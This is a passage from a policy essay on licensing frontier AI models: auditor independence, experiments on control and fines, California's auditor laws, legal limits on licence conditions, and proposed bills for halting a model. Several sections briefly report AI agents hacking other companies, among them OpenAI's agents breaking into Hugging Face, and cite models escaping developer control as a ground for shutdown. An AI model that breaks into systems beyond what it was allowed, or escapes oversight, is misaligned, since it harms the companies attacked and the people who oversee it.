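ISO 14001 had outside audits and the early Responsible Care programme did not, which probably explains much of the difference between their results. Outside audits can't be the only reason, since TRUSTe was an outside certifier too. Penalties also matter. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Jennifer Nash, 2003) compared four trade association programmes. The forestry programme, which could expel members that broke its rules, tended to attract cleaner companies, while programmes without such a penalty were more prone to attract dirtier ones. The comparison covered only four programmes, so other differences between the industries could explain this result.

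The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state regulator and 473 factories, and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). About half the factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

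Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors and how much came from the repeat measurements.

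An audit can be useful even when the company being audited pays for it. Companies generally hire their own auditors for ISO 14001, and Potoski and Prakash still found an improvement. But an auditor checking a management system has less reason to distort the findings than one checking a factory whose pollution is over the limit. A safety audit of an AI model is closer to the factory case, because an unfavourable finding could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

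### What a demand tells the developer

In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2003) model an employer who knows something that a worker doesn't, such as how hard a task is. If the employer offers an unusually large bonus, the worker may conclude that the task is unpleasant or that the employer doubts his ability. The bonus can then discourage him, even though he wants the money.

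A developer can learn from a licensor's demands in the same way. A demand for a new safeguard against one kind of attack suggests that officials know of the attack, which might lead the developer to look for similar weaknesses on its own. A demand for weekly inspections of a single company suggests distrust. A demand for a share of revenue, like the one US officials made of Nvidia, suggests that the licensor is bargaining and will ask for more if the company pays readily.

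An extra condition can increase a developer's trust in its licensor if it comes with evidence of danger that the developer can check. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its licensor is an opportunist who will keep adding demands. Suppose also that an opportunist makes an unexplained demand in 80 per cent of cases and an honest licensor does so in 20 per cent. After one such demand, the developer should raise its estimate to 50 per cent. Suppose instead that the demand comes with evidence the developer can check, which an honest licensor produces in 20 per cent of cases and an opportunist in 10 per cent. The developer should then lower its estimate from 20 to 11 per cent.

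Explaining a demand may require officials to reveal how they learned of a danger or to describe an attack that others could copy. They could show the evidence to the developer in confidence, but that would not reassure other developers. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 left out the evidence, so Anthropic had little basis for deciding whether officials knew something it didn't.

### Experiments on control and fines

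In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested how people react to distrust. They paired Swiss students anonymously. One student in each pair, the agent, had 120 points and decided how many to give up. The other, the principal, received two points for each one given up. Before the agent decided, the principal could leave the choice free or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the experiment. Points were worth money, so a purely selfish agent would give nothing if free and exactly the minimum if controlled.

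| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given without control | Average given with control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 23 | 18 |
| 20 | 31 | 25 |

A minimum stopped the most selfish agents from giving nothing, but many others gave less than they would have given freely. Principals who imposed one therefore earned less on average. In another version, the rules set the ten-point minimum, and agents gave more than when the principal had chosen to impose it. The two versions differ in roughly the way a stated criterion differs from an extra condition aimed at one company.

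The effect seems to be smaller than the first experiment suggested. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 students. Some agents again did less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to outweigh what the minimum gained from selfish agents.

The size of the requirement also matters. All the minimums were well below what uncontrolled agents gave on average. A minimum of 40 points would have raised the average however resentful the agents were. Resentment is therefore most likely to do net harm when a condition requires less than the company was already doing.

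A penalty can also reveal that a breach is less serious than people thought. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied late pickups at ten nurseries in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six began to charge parents 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for each child collected more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Late pickups at the six nurseries rose over the next few weeks to about twice their earlier level, and stayed there after the nurseries dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

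Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have begun to see lateness as a paid service rather than an imposition on the staff. Or they may have feared a worse penalty, such as losing the nursery place, until they learned from the fine that they would lose only $3. The second explanation is about signalling, and it can explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, since removing it did not bring back the old fear.

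In the earlier worked example, a separate fine made developers comply with an extra condition. But the experience of the nurseries suggests that if developers expect to lose their licences for a breach, and the licensor then announces a modest fine for it, some will breach more often. A licensor can make this less likely by setting the fine well above what a developer saves by breaching, and by stating that repeated breaches still put the licence at risk.

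### From students and parents to large companies

A large AI company is much less likely to break a rule out of pique than a student in a laboratory experiment, who spends his own money, meets his partner once and stays anonymous. The company spends its shareholders' money, deals with the same officials for years and has lawyers who review each decision, and the person who felt insulted rarely has the authority to risk the licence.

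But the students in the experiments could not give less than the minimum, so the experiments measured only what they gave beyond it. In an AI company, going beyond the minimum would include reporting a worrying test result that no rule covers, or lending researchers to a government laboratory. These decisions often fall to a few engineers and managers, whose goodwill could matter a lot. Any harm from distrust should appear first in these voluntary acts, which a compliance rate does not measure.

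The threat of a fine can make business leaders less cooperative too. In *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, Ernst Fehr and John List (2004) had chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee industry play a trust game for money. One player sent money to another and asked for some of it back, and in one version could threaten a fine for returning too little. Executives, like students, returned less when the sender made the threat. They returned the most when the sender could have threatened a fine but chose not to.

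Field studies have found similar results, though less clearly. For *Trust and Compliance* (1994), John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai interviewed the managers of several hundred Australian nursing homes about government inspections. Homes whose managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy tended to comply better at a later inspection. But the inspectors may have trusted the managers who were already improving. A nursing home is also much smaller than an AI company, and its manager usually deals with the inspector in person.

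In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a case closer to licensing, that of American industrial facilities that had promised the government that they would police their own compliance with environmental law. The facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. If the same holds for AI, the commitments Anthropic made while its models were off the market are less likely to last than similar ones it made freely, unless officials keep checking.

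### California's laws on AI auditors

California has begun to regulate the people who check AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

AB 1405 creates a licence in the sense used here, but for auditors rather than developers. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. This is an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must supply information such as its working methods and the standards it applies, but doesn't have to pass a test. The text in CalMatters' *AB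 1405* (2026) lets the agency remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after notice and a chance to fix the problem.

SB 813 adds an optional certification for auditors. The agency may designate an auditor as an "independent verification organization" if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire a certified auditor, or to have an audit at all, to do business in the state.

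Neither law gives a model a certificate. Under an earlier draft of SB 813, a state commission would have published minimum standards and advanced standards for systems that "substantially" exceed the minimum, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The two grades might have let customers distinguish excellent developers from adequate ones. Under the final law, a developer can show customers only a report from an auditor whose expertise the state has recognised.

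The fee for an audit doesn't separate careful developers from careless ones, since both can afford it. The findings could separate them, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the developer, not to the state or the public. Neither law requires the developer to publish the report or stops it from hiring a second auditor after a bad result, so customers may see only the favourable reports.

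A developer that shows no audit report might still invite suspicion if everyone knows that an audit is easy to get. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* already advises investors to follow up when a company has no audit record. This pressure should work best on developers that sell to banks and hospitals, which can insist on seeing the full report. It will have less effect on developers whose customers are members of the public who have never heard of the law.

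The legislature also reduced the legal benefit of being audited. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one draft would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Someone injured by the model would have had to overcome that presumption in court. In the signed law, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

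That change probably made an audit a better signal, because a careless developer expects more lawsuits and so would have gained more from the presumption. The final wording also has a weakness, because it makes the fact of an audit relevant without requiring the developer to have done well in it. But the report must list any deficiencies and, where appropriate, ways to fix them. If a developer ignored the deficiencies and an injured customer's lawyer obtained the report, the audit could do the developer more harm than good. That risk is greater for careless developers, so it should deter some of them from getting audited.

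The laws only partly address who pays the auditor. A verifier may accept market rates from the company it assesses if payment doesn't depend on the result. Auditors may not assess their own work, and an individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. A developer can still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency or drop a strict one.

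Auditors already feel this pressure. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they will be invited back. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as those in the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so relying on a company doesn't always lead to a favorable report.

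### What California has signalled to developers

Nine days after he signed the laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). It brought the agency's deadlines forward to May 2027 for the verifiers' criteria and December 2027 for the registry, but the ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029. In the order, Newsom also asked for advice on much stronger measures for large frontier developers, including verifiers stationed inside their laboratories, independent checks of the safety documents they file, and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

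The advice, which arrived in November, recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under this advice, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another order to prepare agencies for bills the legislature had not yet passed (CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026)).

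These proposals would apply to every large developer and would need new legislation, so they are not extra conditions, but developers can still learn from them what to expect. In less than three months, California went from telling developers they did not need an audit to proposing continuous, compulsory audits. A developer deciding whether to invite a verifier in early has to consider the ratchet effect, since its cooperation could show the state what else it can demand.

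To justify the change, the September order cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. Developers knew about many of these incidents, and some had caused them, so they can judge whether the demands are proportionate to the danger. They may attribute part of the urgency to politics, since many people expect Newsom to run for president. But his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has called the November report "a starting point that I will build on", so the demands seem unlikely to disappear when Newsom leaves office.

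If the legislature makes audits compulsory, having one will no longer set a developer apart, and only the results will be informative. The November report addresses some weaknesses of the September laws. It proposes that the state should license verifiers and consider assigning them to companies, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Verifiers would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

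Another proposal would add a surcharge to auditors' fees to pay for public computing facilities. The surcharge has little to do with safety, and while audits remain voluntary, it would discourage careful and careless developers equally from getting audited.

The limits on the proposed shutdown power would give a developer that received an order good reason to think that officials were responding to a danger rather than opening a negotiation. Officials would need compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing control of the model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed.

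## What legal limits are there on extra conditions?

The proposed limits on California's shutdown power would reassure developers, because officials could not use the power for whatever they liked. Legal limits on ordinary licence conditions can also reassure them. In the earlier worked example, a developer that expects large extra demands once it has paid for training never trains its model. If it could rely on a court to strike down excessive demands, it would train. But the same limits can make it harder for a licensor to respond to a new danger. Smith argued that speed may be the most important attribute of an AI regulator, and a regulator that has to defend every demand in court can't always act quickly.

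American and English courts have developed several tests for conditions, many of them in disputes over land. No court appears to have applied any of them to the release of a frontier model.

### Link and proportion in American land permits

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. Officials could get around this by withholding a building permit until the owner gave them some land, so the Supreme Court created two tests. The first, from *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), requires a condition to be linked to the harm that would justify refusing the permit. A couple wanted to replace their beach bungalow with a larger house, and the commission demanded a public right of way along their stretch of beach, arguing that the house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Court rejected the demand because a path along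 the beach would not improve the view from the road.

*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that the condition must be roughly proportionate to the harm. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her plumbing shop in Oregon, and the city told her to give up about a tenth of her land for flood drainage and a cycle path. The cycle path had some link to traffic, but the city had not shown that the path would offset the extra cars the bigger shop would bring.

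Suppose a new supermarket would bring 400 more cars a day to a junction, and the town plans to spend $1 million on enlarging the junction to carry 2,000 more. The supermarket would use a fifth of the new capacity, so a charge of about $200,000 would pass both tests. A charge of $1 million would fail the proportionality test. Even a $20,000 contribution to the town's theatre would fail the link test, because a theatre doesn't reduce congestion at the junction.

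In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court extended both tests to demands for money and to cases where officials refuse a permit because the applicant won't agree to a demand. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) bears on the difference between extra conditions and stated criteria. California's courts had applied the tests to demands that officials made case by case, but not to fees that a legislature set for everyone. George Sheetz had to pay $23,420 towards roads, under a published schedule, before he could put a prefabricated house on his land. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a fee is not exempt merely because a legislature set it. The Court did not decide whether a fee for a whole class of buildings must match the harm as closely as a demand on one applicant.

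### The Newbury test in England

English planning law has a similar test, named after *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment*, which the House of Lords decided in 1980. A council had let a company use two old aircraft hangars as warehouses, provided that it removed them about ten years later. The Lords held that a planning condition must:

- serve a planning purpose and not some other aim;
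- fairly and reasonably relate to the development that the council is permitting;
- not be so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have imposed it.

The condition failed the second requirement, because storing goods in the hangars was no reason to demolish them.

The *Newbury* test doesn't require officials to measure proportion, but English law is strict about payments. In a 2019 case from the Forest of Dean, a company that wanted to build a wind turbine offered 4 per cent of its turnover to a local community fund, and the council counted the offer in the company's favour when it granted planning permission. The UK Supreme Court agreed with the lower courts that the permission was invalid, because a developer may not buy planning permission with benefits unrelated to the use of the land. It made no difference that the company had made the offer willingly. By that standard, the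 15 per cent of revenue that US officials expected from Nvidia would look very doubtful even if Nvidia had proposed it.

### From land to models

The *Newbury* test applies only to planning. A British AI licensor would instead be bound by the broader rule that officials may use a statutory power only for the statute's purposes. The American tests protect property, and in *Koontz* the Court stressed that the demand for money was tied to a particular piece of land. A demand that a developer delay a release or train a new classifier doesn't take property in that sense.

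A demand for model weights or training data could raise a takings problem, because American law treats trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker challenged the government's disclosure of data it had submitted to register its products. The law guaranteed confidentiality for such secrets between 1972 and 1978, then allowed wide disclosure. The Supreme Court held that disclosing data from the earlier period could be a taking, but disclosing later data was not, because the company had known the terms when it applied. On this reasoning, a licensor that wants a developer's weights is much safer legally if it publishes the demand before the developer applies.

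The Court has since limited that ruling. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to let the government demand part of farmers' raisin crop in return for permission to sell the rest, because selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government confers. A court would therefore have to decide whether selling a frontier model is such a benefit, as selling pesticides was in the earlier case. The government would have a good case that it is if the model can help people break into computer networks.

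### Authority and reasons

A US federal agency can impose a condition only if Congress has given it the power. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how lawsuits could undo AI regulation, concluded that no existing agency had the power to run a general licensing regime for frontier models. It relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. Under this doctrine, the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use its power over power station emissions to shift electricity generation away from coal. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's own reading of an ambiguous statute.

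Mark and Scher also considered the Defense Production Act, on which President Biden based part of his 2023 order on AI. They judged that the Act was meant to secure supplies, not to restrict a product. Nine months after they wrote, the Commerce Department turned to export law, under which it already had licensing powers. Whether those powers extend to an AI model is untested.

An agency must also give reasons for its decisions. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a court can strike down a decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence. The reasons must be genuine too. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because its official reason appeared contrived. A license condition with little connection to the danger that officials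 cite could be challenged on the same ground.

These rules probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic much in June 2026, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from most of them, including the usual court review. A company can still argue that the department went beyond its powers altogether, as one of Anthropic's customers did, but the Supreme Court noted in 2025 that such claims rarely succeed. It can also argue that the department violated the Constitution.

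Where the usual rules do apply, setting a new requirement for everyone is slow. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft rule, the public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. Together these steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule. Agencies can skip the public comments in an emergency or where a rule concerns military or foreign affairs, and Mark and Scher wanted Congress to exempt an AI regulator from the White House reviews. Without such exceptions, officials who discover a new danger will be tempted to put a condition in one company's licence, which they can usually do without making a rule.

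### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

A developer would have much stronger protection if releasing a model counted as speech under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. They draw on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged having to get a licence before publishing his encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999, but only for the version of the program that people could read. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

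A model's output may have more protection as speech than its weights. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the output as the speech of the person using the model, who can amplify their views with it much as a company can amplify its political views by spending money. The Supreme Court has also recognised a right to receive speech, even from foreign propagandists. Opponents of regulation could go further and argue that restricting a language model restricts speech, because the model's whole function is to produce text. The Supreme Court has not settled this question.

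If these arguments succeeded, a licence to release a model could be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens. Courts allow such licensing only if the standards are clear, the decision is prompt, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. An extra condition almost by definition violates the requirement for clear standards. The unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 would violate it too if it became compulsory.

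Courts are more lenient towards a scheme that doesn't depend on the content of speech, such as a permit for using a park. They don't require all four safeguards, although the Supreme Court has said that officials still need adequate standards to guide them. The government must show only that the restriction is substantially related to an important interest. If a restriction depends on content, it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A duty to guard model weights against theft doesn't depend on content, but a ban on giving instructions for biological weapons does. Mark and Scher think a carefully drafted ban could survive even the stricter test.

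### Informal threats

The First Amendment applies even to threats that officials make in private. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told insurers she would overlook some of their breaches if they stopped doing business with the group. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment by using her power over the insurers to punish the group's advocacy. Courts look at the official's tone and authority, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

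Commerce Secretary Lutnick's reported phone warning to Sam Altman about GPT-5.6 has some of these features, since Lutnick had just shown what his department could do to a developer. But *Vullo* protects speech, so it would help OpenAI only if a court accepted that releasing a model is speech or that officials were punishing the company for its views. *Vullo* would apply more clearly if officials pressed a developer to change a model's answers about politics, as they pressed Skydance over CBS's news coverage.

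A company must also prove what an official said, which is hard if the official said it by telephone. Even a company that proves its claim may get little compensation. In 2025 an appeals court held that the gun rights group could not get damages from Vullo personally, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### Fair procedure and national security

The constitutional guarantee of due process requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property. A licence counts as property only if the applicant has more than a hope of getting it. If the law says that the licensor must approve anyone who meets the published standards, an applicant that meets them has a claim to the licence. If the licensor may refuse or add conditions as it sees fit, the applicant probably doesn't. The guarantee therefore protects applicants least when the licensor has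 the most freedom to add conditions. Mark and Scher consider the legal risk to a licensing regime small, but advise lawmakers to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

Companies have some procedural rights even in national security cases. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a US naval site. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have had a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence. The court did not question the president's judgement that there was a risk. Anthropic could have made a similar argument about the letter of 12 June, which didn't describe the evidence, but a right to serve foreign customers is less clearly property than Ralls's wind farm projects were.

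Judges also defer to the government on national security in free speech cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups even peaceful skills such as settling disputes, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. In January 2025 it upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, giving substantial weight to official predictions about how China might use Americans' data. Mark and Scher think courts would accept the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons on similar grounds, but might find the loss of control over a model too abstract. They wrote this before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In both Supreme Court cases, Congress had passed a law aimed at the danger. An official who relies on a general export statute has a weaker claim to the same deference,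 though courts have not tested how much weaker.

### Why a company may accept a condition it could defeat

Even a developer with a strong case may decide not to sue, because the delay can cost it more than the condition. In the worked example, the licence is worth 700 to the developer and the extra condition costs 150. If the developer earns the 700 evenly over 12 months, after which its model is out of date, each month off the market costs it about 58. A lawsuit that delays sales by more than about two and a half months therefore costs more than the condition, even if the developer is certain to win. If it has only an even chance of winning, the break-even delay falls to about five and a half weeks.

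Courts often take years to rule on challenges to permit conditions. Coy Koontz applied for a permit to develop land in Florida in 1994, and the Supreme Court decided his case over the conditions in 2013, after his death. A judge can suspend a government order within days, but rarely does so when officials cite national security.

Sheetz avoided the delay by paying his fee under protest, getting his permit and suing for a refund. This works well for money. A developer could also train a classifier under protest, but winning later wouldn't restore its engineers' time or the secrecy of what it had shared with officials.

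A developer also depends on the same officials for its next model. Anthropic and OpenAI release new models every few months, and the Commerce Department both tests them and controls their export. A company that wins in court may find that its next review is slow and be unable to prove why. Its rivals would also benefit from the ruling without paying for the case or annoying officials. This may be why a customer, rather than Anthropic, sued over the June letter.

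A court's test for extra conditions protects a developer mainly when officials expect someone to challenge those conditions in court. Customers and trade associations can help by suing, since they have less to fear from the agency. A law can help more by requiring the government, rather than the developer, to go to court, or by making orders expire.

### Three plans for stopping a model

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the Commerce Secretary explicit power to stop a frontier model. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has published a blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

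| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Named senior officials, then a court |
| On what ground | A present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale | Present or imminent severe harm |
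| Court review | Only constitutional claims for up to 45 days, then full review | Before the model is stopped | The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
| Could officials add an unlisted condition? | Yes, in an emergency order, if it addresses the risk | Unclear, since reports mention only suspension | Yes, by ordering specific safeguards in an emergency |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the risk would have to come from one of a few causes, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon, carries out a cyberattack without human oversight or escapes its developer's control. The secretary could first issue a provisional order for up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and decide within another 30 days. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order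 and prove that the order was justified. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings.

In an emergency, the bill would let the secretary restrict a model until it had a particular safeguard, even one that no published rule requires. But each order would have to state the terms for ending it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Anthropic got no such assurance in June, when Commerce kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed. Outside an emergency, the bill relies on published rules that the department must review every year.

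The main weakness is that court review may come too late. A provisional order could do as much damage as Fable 5's 18 days off the market, and end before any judge had considered whether the secretary had followed the Act.

Another clause would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model or attach conditions to it because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground, apparently including an informal demand. Lutnick's letter in June instead cited the diversion of models to foreign military intelligence, and an official who cited that again could argue that the clause didn't apply. Officials would then face tighter limits when they claimed a catastrophe was imminent than when they claimed something less serious.

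Anthropic's draft would limit the government more. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered outside evaluators would have to report such a risk to the department within 72 hours of finding it. The draft apparently would not allow a letter that takes a model off the market the same evening, like the one Anthropic received in June.

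The draft bill would give developers a strong assurance, but a dangerous model might stay on sale while the judge considered the evidence. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting a power that the government has used against it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that, after the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft.

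ARI would let officials immediately issue an emergency order to halt a model, recall it or require specific safeguards. To keep the order in force beyond 72 hours, the government would have to ask a court, and it would need substantial evidence of severe harm to win. Because the government would have to bring the case, a developer that was afraid of offending the agency would still get a hearing.

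ARI's ordinary rules are less reassuring. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the developer would generally have to stop further development or deployment until they settled the dispute, and the delay would push it to give in. Required safety levels could rise in each review cycle but never fall, and the government might demand more next time from a developer that showed it could do better. ARI presents this as a way to stop companies from weakening their commitments, but it also creates the ratchet effect, in which a company hides what it can do.

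A better law might combine ARI's 72-hour limit with the FRONTIER Act's requirement to state what would end an order. Officials could still respond to a new danger within hours, and the developer would know what it had to do and when a judge would review the case.

### The proposals in December 2026

None of the three plans was law at the start of December. Obernolte had hoped that the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and that a combined package could reach a vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. But on 1 December Trahan was still reworking the bill and might go ahead without him, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported, citing Politico. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. In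 the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, when any bill that hasn't passed will have to be reintroduced. Keith (2026) reports in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is likely to chair the House committee that now has the FRONTIER Act. Until Congress passes a law, the Commerce Department can try to use its export powers again, and a developer that objects will have to decide whether to be the first to challenge them in court.
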